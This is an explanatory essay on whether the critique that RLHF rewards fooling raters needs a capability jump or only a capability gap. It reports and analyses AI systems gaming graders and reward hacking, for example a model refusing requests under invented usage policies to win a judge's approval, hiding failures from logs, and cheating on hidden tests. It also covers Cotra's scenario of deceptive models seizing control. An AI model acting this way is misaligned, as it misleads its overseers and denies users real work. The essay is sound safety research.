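# Whether the rater-exploitation critique of RLHF needs a capability jump or only a capability gap

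## How feedback training works and what the critique says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and mostly for qualities that nobody can define with a rule. People can often pick the better of two summaries without being able to define a good summary. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical reward, then trains the model to increase it. Critics object that the reward measures approval, so a model can earn it by fooling the people who judge. It is less clear how capable a model has to be, compared with its judges, before this objection applies.

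### The training loop

RLHF starts from a model that can already write reasonable text. Developers have trained it to predict the next word across a huge body of writing, and have usually trained it further on examples of good answers. RLHF continues training one copy of this model, called the policy. For any prompt, the policy gives each possible output a probability, and it answers by sampling from that distribution. Developers keep a second copy, the reference policy, frozen so that they can measure how far the policy has moved from it.

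The policy then generates two or more outputs for each of many prompts, and a human rater reads them in pairs and picks the better one. Raters could never read everything that the later training will generate, so developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which output a rater would prefer. The reward model is usually a language model too. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual conversion, which adds a small layer at the end of the model to produce a single score instead of text.

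Fitting needs some link between scores and choices. The standard one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two outputs, and $r(x,A)$ is the score of $A$ as an answer to $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$. The logistic function, $\sigma$, is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one, two or three points gives about 73%, 88% or 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the version that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) traces to Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work, this means maximising the average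 logarithm of $\sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

In the textbook's account, the formula assumes that each output has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. Theoretical papers often go further. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), for instance, assumes that a ground-truth reward captures an output's real quality and that raters' choices follow the formula with that reward as the hidden strength. Such raters make only random mistakes. They choose the better of two unequal outputs more than half the time, and with enough comparisons their errors average out. If real raters consistently favour, say, answers that sound confident, that bias does not average out, and the reward model learns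 it along with everything else.

The last stage is the reinforcement learning. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the usual objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

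The policy is $\pi$, the reference policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $y$ is an output that the policy writes for prompt $x$. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and outputs, so the first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ is a positive number that developers choose to set the price of drifting. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) writes the divergence out in full:

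$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ comes up. The sum is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference policy would rarely have written. Developers include the penalty partly to keep the model's language competent and partly to limit reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

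How much the penalty protects depends on its weight, $\beta$. The policy that exactly maximizes the objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that, asked a hard question, the reference policy admits ignorance 99 times in 100 and bluffs once, and the reward model scores the bluff two points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy bluffs about 7% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it bluffs 36% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.2$ more than 99%. The penalty can therefore limit bluffing, but because it depends only on distance from the starting model, it would limit a real improvement of the same size equally. Some researchers leave it out. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, set the penalty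 to zero by default because they did not find that it improved results.

### AI judges and answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the same procedure with an AI model giving the judgements. The AI judge can supply comparisons for fitting a reward model, or it can score the policy's outputs directly during training. Liu and colleagues took the second approach, using judges that scored each output from 0 to 9. The judges had been trained to imitate the scores of a larger model, which followed written rules on qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. The policy wrote several outputs per prompt, and training reinforced those that scored above the average for that prompt. In a variant, the judge separately assesses each criterion in an explicit list, called a rubric, and a formula combines the assessments into one reward. This extends training to tasks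 with no single right answer, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), it also makes training depend strongly on how good the judge is.

Both methods differ from training on answers that a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's answer with a known solution, and in coding it runs the model's code against tests. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well it is argued. Much of the recent progress in mathematical and coding ability has come from this kind of training, but it only works where a program can check the result. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent work as areas where several outcomes may be acceptable and no deterministic check exists. In these areas, the scores of reward models and AI judges remain proxies for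 what developers want. Human checking also gets more expensive as outputs grow longer, and on tasks near or beyond expert difficulty, human evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. Liu and colleagues describe RLHF and RLAIF as still the predominant way to train models where nobody can check quality directly.

Even when answers can be checked, someone still has to decide what to reward besides correctness (length, style, consistency) and by how much. Reward hacking can also happen without any rater being misled, when a training task rewards the wrong thing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes some computer-use tasks that began at a login screen but supplied no valid password, and ended up rewarding the model for guessing one. Anthropic audited these environments, found that around half either encouraged hacks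 or left room for them, and withdrew the environments from future training runs until it could improve them. The critique of RLHF concerns a narrower kind of reward hacking, rater exploitation, in which the policy learns outputs that score well because the rater misjudges them.

### Where judgement enters the training of current models

The leading laboratories all describe some form of feedback or grading in their 2026 documents, but the detail varies widely, and Anthropic is the most specific. Its September system card says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that the grader in reinforcement learning may be a language model or a deterministic check. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, is a disclosure under EU rules and lists preference data used during reinforcement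 learning. Anthropic released Fable and Mythos 5.2 in November, and the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in that system card's summary of training.

In its EU disclosure for Gemini, Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. It lists reinforcement learning data separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* used the same wording for an older model.

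OpenAI discloses less. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and lists changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning" among its alignment improvements. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers data created by vendors and experienced professionals, conversations from products such as ChatGPT, and synthetic data from OpenAI's own models. It does not mention preference ratings, though its categories are broad enough to include them. People outside the companies cannot tell from statements like these what share of training relies on human judgement, AI judgement or programs.

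Anthropic has also published figures on how its models behave towards the grader. Early in the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5.1, most of the longer coding episodes contained reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. In environments meant to train good conduct, about 5% of episodes contained such reasoning by the end. Anthropic does not think that most of this reasoning led to gaming. It separately counted episodes in which the model cheated, by getting answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and was rewarded for it. These made up about 0.06% of episodes on a large family of coding environments, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Mythos 5.1 and other recent models each attempted to cheat far more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the environments they shared.

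The low rate of rewarded cheating is reassuring about stolen answers, but it has little bearing on rater exploitation because the count doesn't include persuasive wrong answers. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, did the counting, so the figures also leave out any cheating it failed to recognise.

### The critique

The objection to feedback training starts from the formulas above, which include a score fitted to what raters approved but no term for true quality, meaning how good an output is by the standard the developers care about. The score usually tracks true quality because raters tend to prefer better work, which is why RLHF produces useful models. But suppose a user asks the policy for a proof it cannot complete. It could give an honest partial attempt with the missing step marked, or a fluent argument that hides the omission. A rater who notices the omission will reject the fluent version,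 but a rater who misses it will prefer that version, and training will then make hidden omissions more common. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever raters approve.

Liu and colleagues observed something similar with AI judges. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, against a judge that had learned to imitate the ratings of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The policy learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add a self-assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. The larger model rated these outputs highly. So did GPT-4.1, the judge on a public benchmark, where the small model won around 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Probably few human readers would prefer a refusal based on an invented policy to a story, so the result does not carry over directly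 to human raters. But it shows a policy learning to exploit judges that were more capable than it was by any ordinary measure.

In Anthropic's account of its faulty computer tasks, by contrast, the difference in ability between models seems to have mattered a good deal. The company says the faults got through partly because it had tested the environments with older, less capable models, which could not find certain hacks that the newer one found.

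The critique might need a capability jump, meaning a rise in the policy's ability too large and too quick for anyone to repair the evaluation in time. It might need only a capability gap that widens slowly, as more of the policy's work becomes too difficult for the rater to check. Or it might need neither, only a rater whose mistakes are regular enough for the policy to learn. If it needs a jump, anyone who expects AI to improve gradually can discount it, because evaluators would have time to notice each new exploit and correct for it. If regular mistakes are enough, the critique already applies to the models that laboratories are training, and gradual progress is no reason to discount it.

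## The argument premise by premise

Rater exploitation appeared in the work that brought RLHF to modern neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking people which of two video clips was better. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

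The policy was far less capable than the people it fooled. It could only move a robot hand, and it almost certainly had no concept of a rater. It needed only a camera angle that misled people in the same way each time and enough trial and error to find it.

Christiano and colleagues (2017) allowed for random mistakes by assuming that a rater has a 10% chance of answering at random. But the people judging the hand made a systematic mistake. They preferred a hovering hand whenever it looked like a grasping one, so more comparisons from the same camera would not have corrected it.

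### The argument in Yudkowsky and Cotra

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Point 18 is that a reward signal from humans cannot reliably show whether an action was good, because an AI can also get a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give it. Point 20 is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, the best predictor of their answers also predicts their errors, and it will give high scores to whatever makes people err. Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly maximising the reward that humans assign would kill them.

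Ajeya Cotra gives the longer argument in the essay *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). Cotra imagines a company that trains one model by "human feedback on diverse tasks", meaning reinforcement learning on everything from software to business advice, with human judgement as a central part of the reward. Cotra assumes that the company races to build the most powerful model it can, that the method scales far enough to automate scientific research, and that the company takes only basic safety measures.

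Because raters make systematic mistakes, they reward some deceptive outputs more than honest ones. These might include flattery or agreement with a rater's politics. Cotra's starkest example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s. If it had worked out that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would have received more reward for keeping quiet. A model that understands how people train it can deliberately look for such opportunities, behaving well wherever people would notice and deceiving them where that increases its reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Once many copies of the model are running research that nobody can follow, Cotra expects seizing control to bring more reward than continuing to please people.

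In the story, AI progress is very fast, but Cotra presents this as a simplification. Cotra mainly expects slower progress over many years, and thinks the argument would mostly still hold in that case.

Put together, the two versions need five premises:

1. Raters make systematic errors.
2. Training finds those errors.
3. As tasks get harder, exploiting the errors becomes easier than doing the work.
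4. Developers fail to notice or repair this in time.
5. The result is catastrophic.

### Whether raters err in regular ways

People almost certainly have consistent biases, so a better objection is that developers can dilute them by hiring more careful raters or by mixing raters whose biases differ until the errors cancel. Cotra answers both in the essay's *Appendices*. Mixing raters may well help, because a policy gains less from exploiting one rater's biases if it can't identify the rater. But mixing doesn't remove biases that nearly all raters share, and susceptibility to flattery is probably one of them.

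Developers can improve their raters only so far. Cotra considers a series of evaluators in which the model talks to third-graders while sixth-graders rate its honesty, then talks to sixth-graders while ninth-graders rate it, and so on. The hope is that the model learns to be honest in case someone better informed is checking. But the series ends with the best people the developers can hire, and the model is still rewarded for repeating their mistakes, as it would have been for rejecting heliocentrism if the Church's best scholars had rated its answers.

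A regular bias need not do any harm, so the premise is still weaker than it sounds. In Enduro, an Atari driving game, players score by overtaking, which a policy that explores at random rarely manages. The raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiment tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. This differed systematically from the game's score, yet the policy learned better from the raters than the same kind of algorithm did from the score. On matters of taste, there may be no error at all if the developers only want people to like the result. For the critique to work, the errors must favour bad outputs over good ones strongly enough to outweigh the real difference in quality.

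### Whether training finds the errors

A policy learns only from outputs it samples, so reward cannot reinforce a deception the policy never produces. The penalty for drifting from the reference policy further discourages rare outputs. A rater could therefore have many weaknesses that training never teaches the policy to exploit.

That is a good defence against elaborate tricks, but many errors lie close to what a model already does. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes two small language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Under an accurate grader, guessing therefore earns more on average only when the model is more likely than not to be right. One AI judge of similar size, at its default setting,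 accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Guessing therefore earned 0.7 to 0.8 on average, and the models trained against that judge learned to answer everything within 120 training steps, despite a drift penalty. This required no elaborate trick, because an untrained model already guesses.

Some of the errors that training exploits come from the reward model and would not fool the raters. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up the same volley indefinitely. Fresh comparisons during training deal with this kind of failure, because raters can see that the new behaviour is useless. They would not have helped with the robot hand, whose behaviour fooled the raters.

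Another objection is that honesty is simpler for a model than deception, since a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lie. Cotra allows in the *Appendices* that this might be decisive if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception. But Cotra expects honesty to earn significantly less because people's blind spots are so large, and doubts that a slight preference for simplicity would survive steady rewards for deception. The disagreement is about how strongly simplicity favors honesty and how much more reward deception earns, and neither side had measured these effects in 2022.

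Cotra did say what evidence would help. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognising red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will learn to do something else, such as approaching purple ones. Many such successes would suggest that people understand where training fails to make a model pursue reward. They would need that understanding before relying on training to produce a model that doesn't exploit raters' errors.

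### How much of a high score is error

A made-up example shows what happens when training favours outputs by their score. Suppose each output's score is its true quality plus the rater's error. Quality and error are independent, both average zero, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The policy writes 100 outputs and the rater keeps the one with the highest score. If $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of quality and error, the average quality of an output with score $s$ is

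$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

With both standard deviations equal to 1, the rater gives the winner a score of about 3.55 on average, but half of that is error, so its true quality is about 1.77. A perfect rater would have picked an output of quality 2.5. If the standard deviation of the error doubles, the winner's score rises to about 5.6 but its true quality falls to about 1.1.

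Even so, 1.1 is well above the average of zero. Picking the best of 10,000 outputs instead of 100, with the same large errors, raises the winner's quality to about 1.7 and its score to 8.6. Independent, normally distributed errors make people overrate the output they pick and miss better ones, but harder selection still improves quality, however bad the rater is. The critique therefore depends on a more harmful kind of error.

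One possibility is heavy-tailed error, which is usually modest but occasionally enormous. In a crude version, with equal spreads again, one output in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 20 points to the rater's score. Among 100 outputs the trick usually doesn't appear, and the winner's quality averages about 1.6. Among 1,000 it appears more often than not and wins whenever it does, so the winner's average score nearly triples, from about 5 to about 15, while its average quality falls to just under 1. If the error has a true heavy tail, such as a power law, and quality stays normal, the winner's quality eventually falls back towards that of an output picked at random as the number of outputs grows.

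The other possibility is a trade-off between quality and persuasion. For example, an honest answer to a hard question contains caveats, and raters may like it less because of them. Suppose error has twice the spread of quality and the correlation between the two is −0.75, so raters tend to overrate the poor outputs. The best of 100 now scores about 3.55, the same as when quality and error were independent and had equal spreads, but its quality is about 0.9 below average. A developer who saw only the score could not tell the two situations apart. With normal distributions, though, a trade-off can make selection harmful only if error varies more than quality.

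Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a stricter test in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they show that proxies which simply leave something out usually fail. Even a proxy with the seemingly harmless independent errors described above fails, because a policy could score well by producing only outputs with high error and low quality. Picking the highest-scoring outputs from a fixed set doesn't by itself produce such a policy. Training might, since it changes what the policy writes, but the definition doesn't establish how often that happens.

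### Whether harder tasks favour exploitation

Training favors fooling the raters only when that earns more reward than doing the task. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the robot hand grasps the object on 5% of attempts and raters approve all of those, while hovering is easy and fools them half the time. Hovering then earns ten times as much reward. If the policy could grasp the object 90% of the time, grasping would earn more. A more capable policy may therefore exploit its raters less on any given task, which is probably the best reason to doubt that exploitation grows with ability.

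The reply is that developers move on to new tasks, where the policy's honest success rate is low again. If raters also find these tasks harder to judge, cheating gets easier at the same time, and the rater's ability relative to the policy's starts to matter.

Whether raters do find it harder depends on the field. Checking can be much easier than producing, and a computer that verifies a proof is no easier to fool when the theorem is difficult. Cotra accepts in the *Appendices* that asking a model to justify its answers would likely work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration takes unusually little effort and settles the question. In economics, public policy and parts of biology, the evidence leaves far more room for interpretation. Cotra's main essay gives the example of a policy that runs a company's supply chain and visibly improves its day-to-day efficiency, but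 makes it less resilient to a rare shortage, which nobody notices until one happens. Even a very clever rater who scores the work after a month has no way to penalize the lost resilience.

The premise therefore seems true of only some hard tasks. It is most plausible for advice and long projects, whose results arrive late or stay ambiguous.

### Learning to exploit a rater and wanting to

This argument doesn't require a policy to have any goal concerning its raters. In Cotra's training game, the model understands its raters and deliberately acts to win their approval, whereas the robot hand just repeated what had worked.

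Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the step from being trained with reward to seeking reward. Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean only an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Turner argues that training strengthens whatever computations led to a reward, and these need not have been about reward. A robot that earns rewards for putting rubbish in a bin was probably processing information about rubbish and bins when it was rewarded, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. It may later work out that a person presses a button to deliver the reward, but its training has given it no reason to go after the button. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people mostly care about other things.

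Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. Point 16 of his list is that training hard on an exact objective does not create an AI that pursues it, and he uses the same comparison with evolution. But Turner concludes that people should stop worrying about finding an objective that is safe to maximise, while Yudkowsky thinks an AI with some unknown goal is no safer than one that wants reward. Cotra likewise expects a model with motives other than reward to want to end people's control over its training, since they would use that control to change it.

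Turner's argument doesn't affect the claim that training finds raters' errors. Training strengthens hovering that raters mistake for grasping just as readily as it strengthens grasping, whether or not the policy is trying to do anything. The argument also applies less well to language models than to robots, because language models are trained on text about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen existing thoughts about pleasing a grader. Turner noted at the time that the essay had not analysed this case.

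Newer evidence suggests that it matters. A model pursuing the grader's approval and a model pursuing the intended task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the grader's preference conflicted with what users or developers wanted, and then measured whose preference each model followed. The method was applied to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities and without safety training. The checkpoints often followed the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training progressed. In a second test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preference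 from 33% to 86%.

This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to act on its beliefs about the grader, which goes well beyond what the robot hand did. It is weaker evidence about Turner's reward optimizers. A model might follow the grader because it has learned to treat the grader's standards as the definition of a good answer. Such a model might never interfere with the reward. The checkpoints also don't show how o3 would behave after safety training.

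### From exploitation to catastrophe

The claims that developers will fail to repair the problem and that the result will be catastrophic have different grounds from the other premises. OpenAI noticed the problem with the robot hand and fixed it by adding a few white lines. Cotra's essay assumes a minimal safety effort to see what would happen, but doesn't predict that developers will miss later cases, and Cotra says the assumption may well be false. Both writers also argue that repairs might fail, Yudkowsky because capabilities could grow quickly and Cotra because models could learn to misbehave only where nobody will catch them.

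Catastrophe also requires much more than a rater who approves bad work. Cotra compares a model that manipulates its raters during training to the advertisers, consultants and politicians who already manipulate people, and does not consider this an existential threat by itself. In the essay, the danger comes later, when a model with the same habits has real power and little supervision. Someone could accept that RLHF rewards exploitation, and expect it to produce a lot of bad but plausible work, without expecting a takeover.

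Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, holds a similar view. He told Rob Wiblin in an interview that there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up by default with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. But he finds the existing arguments suggestive enough to make the outcome plausible, and thinks that justifies a significant effort to prevent it.

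## Rater error, capability gap and capability jump

Yudkowsky and Cotra both describe raters who make mistakes and a model more capable than its raters. In some versions of the argument, the model also improves very fast. These are three separate conditions, because raters can misjudge work that is well within their ability, and a model can surpass its raters slowly, over many years.

### Three definitions

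Rater error describes the rater at one moment. If $R(y)$ is the rater's score for output $y$ and $Q(y)$ is its true quality, the error is $e(y) = R(y) - Q(y)$. Only some errors give a policy anything to exploit. There must be a worse output $y'$ that the rater scores above a better output $y$, which happens when

$$e(y') - e(y) > Q(y) - Q(y')$$

For the worse output to be rated higher, it must gain more from the rater's error than it loses in quality. This condition does not include the ability of the rater or the model, though a less able rater will usually make more errors of this kind.

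A capability gap is the difference between what the policy can produce and what the rater can check. Both can be measured by how long a task would take a skilled person. Let $P$ be the length of the longest task that the policy usually does well, and $C$ the length of the longest task on which the rater can usually tell good work from bad, with the evidence and time available. The gap is $P - C$, which is positive when the policy is ahead.

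If the policy can do four-hour tasks and the rater can judge ten-hour ones, developers can train on tasks between those lengths. The policy often fails these tasks and the rater usually notices, so reward mostly goes to real improvement. Once the policy can do twelve-hour tasks, every task hard enough to teach it something is too hard for the rater to judge. Real abilities are more uneven than in this example, but it shows why it matters whether the rater or the policy is more capable.

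Research on models that train themselves uses a similar term, "generation–verification gap", with the opposite sign. *Mind the Gap* (2024) and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) both define this gap as positive when checking is easier than generating. The second paper counts a gap as positive when a model picks the right answer from several attempts more often than it produces one in a single attempt.

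A capability jump is a matter of speed. Let $\tau$ be the time developers need to notice that a policy is exploiting its raters, correct the evaluation and retrain. Let $M$ be how much more able the policy can become before the exploit does serious harm. A jump is a rise larger than $M$ within that time:

$$P(t + \tau) - P(t) > M$$

This assumes that the evaluation can be repaired. A good test is whether the same rise in capability would have been harmless over a longer period. If developers could not have repaired the evaluation however long they had, slower progress would not have helped, and the problem is the capability gap.

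METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. This is close to $P$. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. At that pace it grows by about 30% in six weeks and tenfold in a year.

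Whether this is a jump depends on how long repairs take, and people disagree widely about that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Both are discussing safety work in general, which is much broader than fixing a reward. But current progress probably already counts as a jump if evaluation takes years to repair, and probably doesn't if it takes six weeks.

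Developers can also avoid a jump by slowing the policy's improvement. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate the effect of the shorter wait. Superintelligence arrives only about four months later in the model because research continues with the previous AI model during the wait.

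The speed of progress is easier to measure than its level, and the capability gap depends on the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to the work that raters struggle with. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

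### Skill: the rater would miss the flaw anyway

A rater may lack the skill, information or time to check an output, and each problem calls for a different remedy. A rater with a skill gap won't find the flaw even with full information and unlimited time. For example, a person who knows no mathematics will not notice a missing step in a proof.

General ability is an unreliable guide to this kind of skill. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes using one language model to detect another's mistakes. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using a stronger checking model made no clear difference, and same-size pairs from different model families did best. On open-ended trivia questions, a stronger checker did help. The gap therefore has to be measured on each task.

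### Information: the rater sees only part of what happened

The people who judged OpenAI's robot hand knew perfectly well what grasping looks like. What they lacked was a second camera angle. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this problem mathematically. Their rater knows exactly what every outcome is worth, but sees only an observation of it, such as a log file, and has to guess the rest. The rater's score is an average over the possibilities:

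$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

Here $s$ is what happened, $o(s)$ is the part the rater sees, $G$ is true quality, and $B(s' \mid o(s))$ is the probability the rater assigns to $s'$ having happened. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. It then favours the policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, over the policy that maximises $J$, the average of $G$.

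In their simplest example, an assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 10, doing nothing is worth 0, an openly reported failure is worth −5 and a hidden failure is worth −10. Installation works half the time, and a success looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing, so the rater gives it a score of −2. An assistant that tries to install the software and reports its failures gets an average score of 2.5, which matches the true value of its work. One that hides its failures gets an average score of 4, although its work is worth 0 on average.

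If the rater's suspicion rises above 50%, an empty log scores below −5 and honesty scores higher. Lang and colleagues derived a similar threshold for their own example, and in their simulated training the behaviour switched at the predicted threshold.

A rater can also be too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log by default, so such a rater assumes that the assistant skipped it. The policy then learns to print a long record that the rater would rather not read.

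Lang and colleagues call hiding the errors "deceptive inflation", meaning that the policy earns a higher score and the rater overestimates it more. They call printing the needless record "overjustification", where the rater underestimates the policy less but its true quality falls. They prove that, in their setting, if the policy that scores highest under RLHF is not truly the best, and the truly best policy scores lower, the highest-scoring policy must show at least one of these failures.

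The proof is short. Let $\bar{E}^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's results, and $\bar{E}^-$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

The preferred policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. This requires a larger $\bar{E}^+$, a smaller $\bar{E}^-$, or both.

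Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, put the result in a single inequality. Writing $\Delta$ for $J_{\text{obs}} - J$, $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ for the one that RLHF prefers:

$$\Delta(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) - \Delta(\pi^*) \geq J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_{\text{obs}})$$

This is the same condition that makes an error exploitable, applied to whole policies instead of single outputs. In the installation example, the assistant that hides its failures gains 4 points from the rater's error and loses only 2.5 points in true quality.

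The theorem requires only that the policy can act on things the rater doesn't see, not that it is cleverer than the rater. It also doesn't establish whether training would find the preferred policy. The error disappears if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves. A rater who knew that this assistant always hides its failures would score an empty log at −10. Lang and colleagues call such exact knowledge unrealistic, but raters who gradually learn a policy's habits would be partly protected from the error.

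Another remedy is to give the training algorithm a model of what the rater cannot see and how the rater fills in the rest. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it produced the best policy in three. It can't work in every case. For example, a clean success and a success with error-hiding switched on produce the same log, so no number of comparisons will reveal how the rater values each.

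Li and colleagues see the same weakness when evaluators of AI agents look mainly at the final result and do not check the reasoning, tool use or side effects. Sometimes the missing information doesn't exist yet, because people rate an interaction before they know how its advice will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) separates this problem from the one in Lang and colleagues' paper. Cotra's supply chain, which looks efficient until a rare shortage, is an example.

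### Time: checking costs more than anyone will pay

A rater with enough skill and full access may still have only a minute to judge an output. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks this lack of time is the more central problem. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), he is more concerned with AIs that take a great many actions, each of which people could understand if they spent long enough on it. He says people usually picture instead an AI whose actions no human could understand.

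The deciding factor is then how much effort developers can spend on each action. Suppose that AI agents make 100,000 changes to a company's code and the company pays for 1,000 hours of review. That is an average of 36 seconds per change. If a subtle flaw takes three hours to find, the reviewers will miss nearly all such flaws, even though they could find any one of them given enough time.

Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. Reviewers could hardly miss a dangerous action by such a model if they spent the project's whole budget checking it, but they could easily miss it in the review it would actually get. Checking a sufficiently subtle action would cost more than the whole budget, so reviewers could miss it either way.

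Developers can close part of a time gap by collecting fewer, better judgements. In the same 1,000 hours, raters could fully review 333 changes, and developers could train on those alone. Whether that is enough depends on how much a policy learns from each judgement. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each one, a few thorough judgements may be the best choice, a possibility he thinks people often neglect.

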